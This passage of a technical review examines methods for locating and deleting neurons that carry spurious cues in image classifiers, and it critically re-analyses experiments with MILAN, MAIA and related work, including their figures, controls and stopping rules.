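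Singla and Feizi found the units in a network trained to resist tiny input changes, but ran their noise tests on ordinary networks. An engineer who follows this procedure learns which cues to worry about, but still has to find the matching units in the network that needs repair before deleting them.

### Starting from mistakes

Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, look for units that explain why a model gets certain images wrong. Write f for the last-layer activations on a misclassified image. They search for a small change ω to these activations that makes the prediction correct, by minimising

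loss(f + ω, correct class) + 0.1 · |ω|₁ + 0.01 · |ω|₂

The first penalty adds up the absolute values of the changes and pushes most of them to zero, which leaves a short list of units. A negative change means the unit was too active for the correct answer, and a positive one means it was not active enough. Ju and colleagues take the five leading units for each mistake and rank units by how often they appear across all the mistakes in a class. People then look at generated pictures of what activates the leading units and choose the units that seem unrelated to the class.

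On Waterbirds, Ju and colleagues inspected 30 of 2,048 units and picked six that showed water or forest. In a flower classifier, they found a unit that responds to a watermark on photographs of sweet peas. They retrained the final layer with a penalty on the selected units' influence on the class, rather than deleting the units, because every class draws on every unit in the last layer. Accuracy on the flower classifier's worst class rose from 33.33% to 58.33%, while average accuracy fell from 84.66% to 84.26%. The dataset has only 40 to 258 photographs per class, so a few photographs may account for the gain.

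Singla and Feizi avoided searching for cues through a model's errors because a cue may be the reason the model gets images right. The tag on the horse photographs caused few visible errors as long as the test photographs had it too. A test set in which the cue conflicts with the correct label would reveal the errors, but an engineer must already know the cue to build one.

### Deleting each unit in turn

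The most direct way to find out whether a network uses a unit is to delete the unit and test the network again. This needs only labelled test images but a lot of computation. Testing 2,048 units on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images requires about 100 million classifications.

Bau and colleagues' 2020 study deleted units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network used to classify places, and measured the loss of accuracy on individual classes. For "ski resort", the four of the layer's 512 units whose deletion did the most damage detect snow, mountains, trees and houses. Deleting all four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%. Deleting the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy over all 365 classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. Ranking units by their effect on overall accuracy would therefore have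 missed these units. Zhou and colleagues found that deleting any one of more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced accuracy on some class by over 10%, but reduced overall accuracy by less than 1%.

Measuring accuracy separately for each class makes misleading results more likely. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, and among 1,000 classes some will show a large drop by chance. Bau and colleagues guarded against this by ranking units on training images and then measuring on other images how much accuracy fell when the units were removed.

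A ranking of this kind finds useful units, including those that detect spurious cues. Units for snow and trees help the network recognise ski resorts, but the snow unit may well be detecting a spurious cue, since a ski resort may have no snow in summer. The ranking also depends on the test images. On photographs containing text that correctly names the class, deleting a text unit lowers accuracy, so the unit looks useful, but on a conflict test set the same deletion may raise accuracy. An engineer who wants to remove a cue should measure accuracy on both sets of images. Even then, ranking units one by one will miss those that have duplicates.

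### When a label does not show use

Bai and colleagues compared labels with the effects of deletion in a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes of land cover. They labelled the units in the network's last block with Describe-and-Dissect and counted the most common words. "Fishing" appeared in the labels of 41.65% of the units, and "pink" or "purple" in those of 29.74%. If the counts refer to the block's 2,048 output units, that is 853 and 609 units. They then deleted each group and measured accuracy, in per cent:

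| Class | No deletion | "Fishing" deleted | "Pink"/"purple" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual crop | 95.00 | 95.00 | 88.33 |
| Forest | 98.00 | 98.00 | 0.00 |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 93.67 | 93.67 | 0.00 |
| Highway | 96.00 | 96.00 | 62.00 |
| Industrial | 96.80 | 96.80 | 0.00 |
| Pasture | 91.50 | 91.50 | 0.00 |
| Permanent crop | 90.80 | 90.80 | 18.80 |
| Residential | 98.67 | 98.67 | 0.00 |
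| River | 92.80 | 92.80 | 76.00 |
| Sea or lake | 97.33 | 97.33 | 0.00 |
| Average | 95.26 | 95.26 | 24.33 |

The units with the most common label in the block made no difference, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the labels that the model classifies land by signs of fishing. Deleting those units would not have fixed the problem.

The choice of images used for labelling probably explains why removing 40% of a block changed none of the figures. Bai and colleagues labelled the units with everyday photographs from ImageNet and *Network Dissection*'s collection as well as satellite images. A unit can respond to fishing scenes in the photographs but not to satellite images, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the choice of such images as a neglected source of unstable labels.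 Labelling units with the kind of images the model will be used on is a sensible precaution.

The results for "pink" and "purple" are harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues conclude that these colours are spuriously correlated with the six classes whose accuracy fell to zero. The deletion shows that the network depends on the units, but it doesn't show that the colours are spurious. It also doesn't show that the units encode the concept in the label, a limitation that *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes of interventions in general. Bai and colleagues also report no comparison with removing 609 random units. Removing that many at once may distort the later computation enough that the network assigns nearly every image to a few classes, which would explain why six classes scored zero while annual crops kept 88.33%.

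Another experiment, on a network for aerial images, did include a control with random deletions. The researchers deleted the 58.98% of units in one layer whose labels no other unit shared, then retrained the final classifier. Accuracy was 72.04%, compared with 69.95% after deleting the same number of random units and 71.63% with no deletion. The difference is small, but it can be attributed to the choice of units.

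One response to the EuroSAT result is to require that a unit pass two tests. In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that tell real images from faked ones and tend to learn the traces of particular faking tools. They score each unit separately on how closely its weights align with the real-or-fake decision and how closely they align with differences between tools. They then weaken the units that are above the median on the decision score and near the top on the tool score. The decision test would exclude units like the "fishing" ones if their weights had little bearing on the decision. The method requires training images labelled by tool, which for printed text would mean labels for the words.

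### Reading spurious concepts from the weights

All of these methods need someone to mark the cue, recognise it or build a test that exposes it. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to find spurious concepts without annotation. They study vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. They look for the concepts in the features of a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, rather than in the transformer's own units. They train the transcoder to reproduce part of each layer's computation using a dictionary of 6,144 features, of which about 35 are active at a time.

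Each feature *s* has decoder vectors, which describe what it adds to later layers, and each feature *t* has an encoder vector, which describes what activates it. The weight between two features is

w(*s* → *t*) = (sum of the decoder vectors of *s* for the layers up to *t*) · (encoder vector of *t*)

This weight is the same for every image. It can be large even for features that almost never appear together, which Chen and colleagues regard as interference, so they multiply it by how often the two are active at once:

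ŵ(*s* → *t*) = P(*s* and *t* both active) · w(*s* → *t*)

A test on 50 ImageNet classes checked whether the adjusted weights identify features that affect CLIP's accuracy. Replacing the ten features with the highest adjusted weights by their averages lowered accuracy from 60% to 22%. Replacing ten random features gave 66%, and replacing the ten with the highest unadjusted weights gave 48%.

The search for spurious concepts starts with a feature that strongly raises the score of a class. The candidates are other features that have a high weight to it but are rarely active with it in photographs of that class. The photographs come from three datasets, so that the bias of one doesn't dominate. The search found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". Both match cues that earlier researchers had found by other means.

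Two classes are too few to judge the method well. The rule would miss a cue that appears in nearly every image of a class, such as water behind waterbirds, because the cue would be active together with the class and count as a genuine part of it. Chen and colleagues elsewhere attribute high weights between features that rarely occur together to interference, so some of the candidates may be false alarms, and only an ablation can show which ones are. A person still has to look at the top images to find out that a feature means "graffiti".

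Their removal experiment, on Waterbirds with CLIP, uses a different selection rule. They traced which features mattered for images with water backgrounds and which for images with land backgrounds, assumed that the features common to both described the bird, and replaced the rest with their average values. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. Replacing an equal number of random active features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds over land to 22%, so the choice of features mattered. The method still requires a form of annotation, because the images must be sorted by background.

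Finding these units may not require much annotation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identified a spurious feature, again graffiti, by analyzing a single image, and then ablated it. The result was close to that of SpuFix, an existing method for correcting spurious features, which suggests that a feature found in one image can account for much of a cue's effect across its class.

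## Deleting text units from an image classifier

In 2022, Evan Hernandez and colleagues at MIT tested whether they could repair a classifier by deleting the text units that MILAN had found in it. The experiment is small, the last of three demonstrations in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, but its numbers let readers estimate how much of the classifier's shortcut the deletion removed.

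### A network trained on lettered pictures

Hernandez and colleagues took 1,000 training photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the top left corner of half the photographs in each class. The test set had 100 photographs per class, each with a randomly chosen class name printed on it. The design imitates the "iPod" label on the apple, except that this network learned the cue from its own training photographs.

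The network was a ResNet-18 with random starting weights. The researchers held back a tenth of the training images, about 1,000, as a validation set, and stopped training when the loss on those images had not improved for four passes through the data. The validation images had the same mix as the training images, so about half carried a truthful name and none carried a misleading one. The researchers later used the same validation images to decide which units to delete.

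The misleading text lowered the trained network's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, from 69.9% on images without it to 58.8% on the conflict test set. The network had clearly learned to do more than read the names, since a network that only read them would score about 10% on the conflict set, where a random name is right one time in ten. Half of the training images had no text, so the network had to learn something about the objects to classify them.

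The overall accuracy of 58.8% understates the damage because the text is truthful on a tenth of the test images. If the network got 99% of those images right, it got only about 54% of the others right (0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 54.3 = 58.8).

### From 300 text units to 13 deletions

MILAN described 1,024 units, which matches the sum of the 64 channels in a ResNet-18's first layer and the 64, 128, 256 and 512 output channels of its four main stages. The keyword search from the previous section returned 300 text units. MILAN described one of them, in the third stage, as "words and letters", and it was active on the printed words "airline" and "truck".

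The researchers took the count of 300 text units as confirmation that the network had devoted substantial capacity to the printed names. That may be right, but they give no count for the same network trained without the names, and ordinary ImageNet photographs contain many signs and packages with text. They found 213 face units in models trained on ordinary ImageNet and still found 142 in the same designs trained on a version with blurred faces, which suggests that the number of text units could be high even without the printed names. They inspected every unit that the keyword search returned for faces but describe no such check for text, so some of the 300 may be mislabelled.

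To choose an order of deletion, they removed each text unit on its own, measured how far validation accuracy fell, and put the unit back. They then deleted the 300 units one after another, from the smallest fall to the largest, testing the network on the conflict set as they went.

Accuracy on the conflict set rose by 4.9 points after 13 deletions. With the measure defined in the first section:

share of the gap closed = (63.7 − 58.8) / (69.9 − 58.8) = 4.9 / 11.1 = 44%

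After the edit, 6.2 points of the loss remained. The error rate fell from 41.2% to 36.3%, which the paper also expresses as a 12% reduction. MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* reports a 5 percent increase in accuracy and doesn't mention the remaining loss. Hernandez and colleagues state that the edit did not completely eliminate the reliance on text.

Accuracy peaked when only 13 of the 300 text units (about 4%) had been deleted. Up to that point, each deletion raised accuracy by an average of 0.38 points, and at that rate about 30 deletions would have closed the whole gap. But further deletions lowered accuracy at least as much as they raised it.

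### Knowing when to stop

The researchers used the conflict test set to choose 13 as the number of units to delete. An engineer who tunes an edit on a test set and then reports the score from that set will overstate the gain, because the best point on a bumpy curve is partly luck. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody could test the model on such a set after every deletion. Their appendix offers a rule that doesn't need one, which is to keep deleting units until validation accuracy begins a permanent decline. Under this rule, they would have stopped at 8 units.

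| Stopping point | Units deleted | Accuracy on conflict set | Share of gap closed | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 58.8% | 0% | 11.1 points |
| Decline in validation accuracy | 8 | 61.9% | 28% | 8.0 points |
| Best result on the conflict set | 13 | 63.7% | 44% | 6.2 points |

The 28% is the better estimate of how well the method would work for someone with no conflict images. It is still a little optimistic, because the researchers describe the rule as one option and tried it on a single network, whose conflict results they already had.

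The rule also has a bias that the paper does not discuss. Half of the validation images carry a truthful name, so reading the name improves validation accuracy. Suppose the network classifies 98% of the images with names correctly and 70% of the others, for an average of 84%. A perfect repair would make it ignore the names and score about 70% on both kinds, lowering validation accuracy by about 14 points. The rule treats a lasting drop as a sign that the deletion has gone too far, even though a successful deletion should cause some drop. It will therefore tend to stop too early, and this bias grows with the network's reliance on the names.

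An engineer who knows that the cue is printed text can choose the number of deletions without touching the real test set until the end. About 500 of the held-back images had no text on them, and printing random names on those would create a small conflict set for making this choice. This requires no extra knowledge, because the engineer must already suspect text to search the descriptions for "word" and "letter". The engineer would still need another way to decide when to stop deleting units if the cue were hard to add to a photograph, such as a camera angle.

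### The order of deletion

The same validation images determined the order of deletion, and this probably did more harm than the stopping rule. The names printed on these images are always correct, so the text units that most influence the class scores look useful and are placed near the end of that order.

In an invented example, unit A detects the word "truck" and has a large weight to the truck class. Removing it makes the network misclassify 10 more of the 1,000 validation images but classify 30 more conflict images correctly. Unit B responds weakly to lettering in general, and removing it changes no validation answers and corrects 3 conflict images. The ranking deletes B first, although A causes ten times as many errors on conflict images. Since 300 units were ranked for deletion and accuracy peaked at the thirteenth deletion, the network could well have kept most units like A.

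The first 13 units caused errors on the conflict set, even though the network could do without each of them on the validation set. A plausible reason is that the object and the word in a lettered validation image point to the same class, so the network can still answer correctly with less evidence from the word. In a conflict image they usually point to different classes, so a small change in the evidence from the word can determine the answer.

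The ranking is also coarse, because the smallest possible change in accuracy on 1,000 validation images is 0.1 points. Most single deletions in a network of this size probably change only a few answers, so many of the 300 units must have tied or differed by an image or two. A second validation set of the same size might have produced a noticeably different first 13.

Ranking units on conflict images made from validation photographs would avoid the main problem. An engineer could score each unit by the number of answers its removal corrects on images with a wrong name, minus the number it makes wrong on images with no name. Unit A would then rank above unit B.

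### How firm the figures are

As a control, Hernandez and colleagues ranked all 1,024 units by the same test, whatever their descriptions, and deleted them in order. Accuracy on the conflict set rose by less than one point. Deleting the units selected by their text descriptions therefore helped far more than deleting dispensable units in general. The control also roughly indicates how much choosing the best point on the curve inflated the result. If "less than one point" is the highest gain on the control's curve, this inflation probably accounts for only a small part of the 4.9 points.

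A stricter control would have deleted random sets of 13 units from the same layers, chosen to change validation accuracy about as much as deleting the text units did. The researchers could have run this control, since the same paper compares its orderings with five random ones in a separate experiment on what different kinds of unit contribute. Without it, deleting the text units may have helped partly because of where they are in the network.

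The gain is uncertain because the test set has only 1,000 images, of which the 13 deletions corrected 49 more than they spoiled. If they corrected 99 and spoiled 50, for example, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.2 points, and the 95% range would run from about 2.5 to 7.3 points, or from 23% to 66% of the gap. The range may be wider if the test set repeats photographs, because repeated photographs add less information than new ones. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so a test set of 100 per class probably either uses each photograph twice, with different names, or merges some of ImageNet's classes.

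These results come from one training run of one network. A second ResNet-18 with different starting weights would develop different text units, and nobody knows how much the 44% figure would vary between runs.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because the reference figure of 69.9% comes from the network trained on lettered pictures. As the section on training explained, a network learns little about the object from a picture once it can read the answer in it. A ResNet-18 trained on the same 10,000 photographs without printed names might have recognised the objects better. If it had reached 74%, the total loss from the cue would be 15.2 points, and the deletion would have recovered 32% of it. Deleting text units can't recover the part of the loss that comes from core features the network never learned.

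The paper also gives no accuracy on text-free images after the deletion, and its validation curve mixes images with and without text. It is therefore unclear whether deleting the 13 units, which raised accuracy on the conflict set, also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Keeping the reliable units and refitting the rest

Two years later, several of the same researchers tried a more thorough approach to a different cue. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, a system built around GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. MAIA writes and runs small programs that test a unit. It can retrieve the images that activate the unit most, generate new ones, edit existing ones and record how the activation changes. Unlike MILAN, which describes a fixed set of images, MAIA can form a hypothesis about a unit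 and check it.

The cue was the background. Spawrious is a collection of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds: Labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. In the training set, each breed tends to appear in one setting, such as snow or jungle, and in the test set the pairings change. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 22,810 of these pictures and held back 2,534 with the same biased pairings. They then worked on the 512 units of the last layer, in three steps:

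1. They fitted a new linear classifier to the activations on the held-back pictures, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. They adjusted the penalty until 50 units were left.
2. MAIA tested each of the 50 and judged it "selective" if it responded to one breed only, across different settings, and "spurious" otherwise. It kept 22.
3. They fitted another linear classifier to those 22 units, without the penalty, again on the biased pictures.

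The table gives accuracy on the test set. For "Balanced", the researchers fitted the classifier on each of ten sets of 320 pictures without the biased pairings and averaged the results.

| Units used | Number of units | Pictures used for refitting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 512 | none | 73.1% |
| Left by the penalty | 50 | biased | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | biased | 70.5% |
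| Left by a stronger penalty | 22 | biased | 75.7% |
| Chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 23 | biased | 78.6% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's descriptions | 23 | biased | 69.0% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | biased | 83.7% |
| Left by a tuned penalty | 147 | balanced | 83.0% |
| Left by a stronger penalty | 22 | balanced | 86.5% |

MAIA's selection gained 10.6 points over the original network. The first step contributed 4.8 points, before anyone had examined what the units respond to, and replacing the 50 units with MAIA's 22 added the other 5.8. Having fewer units does not explain the second gain, since both control methods of cutting the 50 to 22 on biased pictures lowered accuracy. The comparison with the stronger penalty is slightly uneven, because that classifier kept its penalty and MAIA's had none. The 100 random selections, which also had no penalty, did worse.

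MILAN did much less well, with units chosen from its descriptions giving 78.6%, only 0.7 points more than using all 50. Choosing units from GPT-4V's descriptions of the most activating images gave a worse result than random choice, although MAIA runs on the same model. MAIA's experiments seem to have made the difference. A dog unit whose strongest images all show a corgi in the snow may depend on the corgi or on the snow, and only a picture of a corgi somewhere else can settle which. However, the selection criteria also differed, as the researchers picked units whose MILAN or GPT-4V descriptions concerned dogs rather than backgrounds, while MAIA rejected any unit that responded to more than one breed.

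MIT CSAIL's summary of the work, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), stresses that MAIA achieved this without being given unbiased examples. MAIA could, however, generate such examples itself. Its image generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Spawrious pictures came from version 1.4 of the same program, so MAIA could produce a corgi in the desert in nearly the style of the dataset. The instructions also listed the five settings in the pictures, but not which breed was paired with which setting. The method would probably lose some of this advantage in areas such as medical scans, where a general image generator is less reliable.

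MAIA makes mistakes. In one case it generated a single underwater picture that strongly activated a unit, then described the unit too specifically without testing anything else. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision. They also found that its descriptions improved with a better image generator, so it would probably work better with current tools.

### Why the two results are not comparable

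The MAIA and MILAN experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between MAIA's 10.6 points and MILAN's 4.9 to the better search for units alone. MAIA's Spawrious experiment discarded 490 of 512 units in the last layer, whereas MILAN's text experiment deleted 13 of 1,024 spread over the network. More importantly, the Spawrious experiment refitted the weights of the remaining units.

Deleting a unit leaves the weights on the remaining units unchanged. If a class score was the sum of 3 from a core unit and 2 from a text unit, deleting the text unit leaves 3, and the classifier may now choose another class whose score didn't depend on text. Refitting can raise the core unit's weight to compensate. It can also bring the shortcut back, because the background still predicted the breed in the pictures used for refitting. Any of the 22 remaining units that carried some information about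 the background could have received a large weight. The rise in accuracy suggests that they carried little, or at least less than the units MAIA had rejected.

The table has no row for deletion alone, in which MAIA's 22 units would keep their original weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing units and how much from refitting. There is also no test set without the cue, so the share of the gap closed has no proper reference. If the best balanced result, 86.5%, is used instead, MAIA's selection closed 79% of the gap, MILAN's closed 41%, and the 50 units without any descriptions closed 36%. The reference for these shares is a classifier refitted on better data, whereas the reference for the 44% in the text experiment is the same network's accuracy without misleading text.

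### Later work

Researchers seem to have developed new methods in 2025 and 2026 rather than repeat either experiment, so each result is still based on one network. Some of the newer methods address weaknesses in the 2022 design, particularly its dependence on descriptions and its choice of how many units to delete.

*NeuronTune* (2025) selects units without descriptions and without labels for the cue. For each class *y* and unit *i*, it compares typical activations on the images that the network gets wrong and the images it gets right:

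δ(*i*,*y*) = median activation on misclassified images of *y* − median activation on correctly classified images of *y*

A positive δ marks the unit as relying on a spurious cue, because a unit that is most active when the network fails is probably supplying misleading evidence. The paper proves that this rule works in a simplified linear model with two classes. But the rule depends on the data including some images in which the cue is misleading, and in the text experiment, the validation images never carried a wrong name. The misclassified trucks would mostly have been those without lettering. A unit for the word "truck" is inactive on those images, so its δ would be zero or negative and the rule would probably miss it.

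*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) deletes the units with the largest weights or gradients, where a gradient measures how strongly the loss reacts to a small change. It removes only the top three units in each convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 and records the change in accuracy separately for each group of images. It then uses pruning to aid retraining, contrasting two versions of the model during 20 further passes through the data. Deleting units helps locate the problem, which retraining then repairs by adjusting the weights.

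Changing only one weight avoids the question of how many units to delete. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) looks for the weight whose change most reduces the loss on the worst group. Deleting a last-layer unit in a ten-class network removes its contribution to all ten scores, but changing one last-layer weight affects only one score. This could preserve the unit's contribution to the classes for which it is useful. The search needs images sorted by class and cue, which the 2022 stopping rule was meant to avoid.

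Deleting the units for one spurious concept is unlikely to be enough for a class that relies on several, because the others would remain. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* examines the most relevant last-layer units of a ResNet-50 for 26 ImageNet classes and sorts them by whether they match valid or spurious concepts. For the class "ox", the researchers generated pictures of the spurious concepts and compared their ox scores with those of real ox photographs. The scores became harder to tell apart when a picture combined several of these concepts, so testing the concepts one at a time would underestimate their joint effect.

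## Units that carry several features and units that duplicate each other

Deleting 13 text units recovered 44% of the accuracy that the ResNet-18 had lost to misleading names, and further deletions did not help. The order of deletion was poor, but two problems would have remained with a better one. Some units respond to both the word and the object, so deleting them also removes evidence about the object. Other units carry the same information, so deleting only some of them leaves that information in the network.

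### A mixed unit in numbers

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a picture shows a truck, and the picture does show one. Let *c* be the strength of the core evidence, such as wheels and a cab. Let *t* be the evidence from a printed word: +1 if the word is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is no word. The classifier answers correctly when its score is above zero. It has three units, each with a weight of 1:

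- a text unit with activation *t*
- a core unit with activation *c*
- a mixed unit with activation 0.6*c* + 0.8*t*

score = *c* + *t* + (0.6*c* + 0.8*t*) = 1.6*c* + 1.8*t*

(Many real units can't go below zero. The example ignores this to keep the arithmetic short.)

A clear picture of a truck with the wrong word on it has *c* = 1 and *t* = −1. The score is −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong. Deleting the text unit changes the score to 1.6*c* + 0.8*t* = +0.8, which gives the right answer. But if the truck is partly hidden and *c* is only 0.4, the score is 0.64 − 0.8 = −0.16, so the word still decides the answer even though no remaining unit responds to text alone.

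Deleting the mixed unit as well removes all influence of the text, but it also cuts the weight of the core evidence from 1.6 to 1.0. That does no harm as long as nothing else in the picture counts against "truck". Suppose, though, that a misleading background lowers the score by 0.5. The last column of the table shows what happens to a partly hidden truck on such a background, with no word on it at all:

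| Units deleted | Clear truck, wrong word | Partly hidden truck, wrong word | Partly hidden truck, no word, misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | −1.16 | +0.14 |
| Text unit | +0.80 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| Text unit and mixed unit | +1.00 | +0.40 | −0.10 |

The second deletion corrects the classification of one picture but makes the classifier misclassify another. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many pictures of each kind the classifier will process.

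Suppose that in this example *c* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the background is ignored. Every picture without a word then has a positive score. When a wrong word is added, the original classifier gets every picture wrong, because *c* would have to exceed 1.125. After the text unit is deleted, *c* only has to exceed 0.5, so the classifier gets half the pictures right. Deleting every pure text unit therefore closes 50% of the gap, and the mixed unit accounts for the rest.

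A weight of −0.8 would be better than zero for the text unit here, because its contribution would exactly cancel the text in the mixed unit. The score would then be 1.6*c*, which keeps all the core evidence and doesn't depend on the text. Refitting the final layer can find such a weight, and removing a direction instead of a unit aims at the same result. Deleting the text unit prevents this cancellation because it sets the unit's contribution to zero.

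### Why networks mix features

One reason for mixed units is that when there are far more features than units, not every feature can have its own unit, so units have to respond to several features (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. In a network layer, the dimensions are the units.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built very small networks in which this happens. The input *x* is a list of artificial features, each of which can be zero most of the time. The network squeezes the list into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

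*h* = W*x*

*x*′ = max(0, Wᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature, and *b* is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, giving more weight to more important features.

A network with two dimensions for representing five features kept more of them when they were rarer. When all five were usually active, it kept the two most important ones. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

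Five features arranged in a pentagon have directions 72° apart, so they interfere. If one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours appear to be active with strength cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two with strength −0.81. Replacing negative values with zero removes the −0.81, and adding a slightly negative constant *b* can remove the 0.31. This filtering works less well when several features are active together, because their errors add up, so superposition helps only when features are rare.

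When a layer replaces negative values with zero, each feature is also somewhat more likely to line up with a single unit. Elhage and colleagues note that some units in real networks match just one feature, including curve detectors in the early layers of an image classifier. An engineer can therefore expect to find both units that match one feature and units that mix several.

Shortage alone tends to combine features that rarely occur together, since these interfere least. It could account for the unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. A spurious cue is a different case, because by definition it accompanies its class in the training data. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks preferred to store correlated features at right angles to each other, where they don't interfere. If there was no room for that, the networks put them side by side. If there was still too little room,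 two correlated features *a* and *b* merged into one:

(*a* + *b*) / √2

In one experiment, six features, grouped into three pairs, had to share two dimensions. The two features in each pair were always active together, but their strengths were unrelated. When the features were active in less than about 5% of inputs, all six kept separate directions. Between 5% and 15%, one pair merged, and at about 25% and above, all three pairs did.

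For a classifier, a merged feature would be worse than a mixed unit. If *a* is the word "truck" and *b* is the look of a truck, the merged feature has the value 0.71 both for a truck without the word and for the word without a truck. Later units can't distinguish the two cases, so deleting any set of them would not help. In the text experiment, half the pictures of each class had no word, which made the correlation weaker than in these pairs and merging less likely.

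It is hard to know how much of this applies to image classifiers, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Mixing might be more common in classifiers because their task is different. The networks in the study had to reconstruct every feature, so confusing two of them increased the error. A classifier only has to get the label right, and when the word and the object indicate the same label, adding them together does little harm to its accuracy. A ResNet-18 with 512 units in its last layer and only ten classes may have mixed units for this reason, even though it has no shortage of units.

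Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional image classifiers on small colour photographs with and without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit's activations during training. Individual units in the networks with batch normalisation were less specific to one class but carried more information about the classes overall. ResNets use batch normalisation, so their units may be less specialised than those of older designs.

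Theoretical work on shortcuts often assumes that one unit can carry several features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) splits the weights of every unit in a small network into a core part, a spurious part and two others, so a unit can combine them in any proportion. *NeuronTune* also assumes a blend in its proof, but notes that the combination in real networks is usually more complicated than a weighted sum. It also warns that a unit it flags as biased may represent more than spurious attributes.

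### Three kinds of unit in a skin classifier

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for mixed units in a network trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions. Of the 17,881 benign photographs in their collection, 8,349 show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin. None of the malignant ones do, so a patch always indicates a benign lesion in the training data. To test the network on the missing combination, the researchers pasted patches into 479 malignant test photographs.

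Researchers trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and then refitted only its last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of images for each combination of lesion and patch. Refitting zeroed 96% of the last-layer weights, leaving about 80 of the 2,048 units in use. On Waterbirds, the same procedure zeroed 65%.

Le and colleagues then drew heatmaps of where individual units were active, and they describe three kinds:

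- Spurious-only units responded to the patch, to bare skin or to the edges of the image, and very little to the lesion. The researchers found these among the units that refitting had switched off.
- Core-only units responded to the lesion even when a patch was present. These were among the units with large weights after refitting.
- Mixed units responded to the centre of the lesion when there was no patch, but switched to the patch when there was one. Refitting kept some of these.

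A unit that switches differs from the one in the worked example, which adds two signals and so still carries some information about the lesion when a patch is present. The switching unit seems to lose that information when the cue appears, and adjusting its weight cannot recover it.

Le and colleagues show one example of each kind and give no counts, so their examples are evidence that mixed units exist, but not that they are common. They also allow that the heatmaps may be inaccurate.

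Their accuracy figures raise another doubt. These are averages over five training runs, in per cent:

| Test photographs | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Before refitting, pasting a patch onto photographs of malignant lesions barely affected how well the network classified them. If the network took patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done much worse. After refitting, photographs with patches were easier to classify for both benign and malignant lesions, which couldn't happen if a patch only counted towards one class. Perhaps the network can tell a pasted patch from a real one. In the refitting data, every pasted patch was on a malignant lesion and every real one on a benign lesion, so the difference would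 have perfectly predicted the class of any photograph with a patch. In that case, refitting may have kept some patch-sensitive units because they were useful, rather than because it failed to separate the patch from the lesion.

Finding out how common mixed units are requires measuring every unit. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a score that estimates how much each unit depends on spurious features, and applies it to convolutional networks and vision transformers.

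### Why deleting one copy changes little

Now take a classifier with no mixed units. It has one core unit with a weight of 1 and five text units that all carry the same signal *t*, each with a weight of 0.4:

score = *c* + 5 × 0.4*t* = *c* + 2*t*

For a clearly visible truck with the wrong word, the score is 1 − 2 = −1. Deleting one text unit raises it to −0.6 and deleting two raises it to −0.2, but the answer stays wrong until a third deletion makes the score positive, at +0.2.

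An engineer who deletes the five units one at a time will find that no single deletion changes the answer, and may conclude that the classifier doesn't use them, even though together they determine the answer. Recording scores as well as answers would help, because each deletion raises the score by 0.4. Testing units in pairs would not help here, because changing the answer takes three deletions. It also requires many tests, since a layer of 2,048 units has about 2.1 million pairs.

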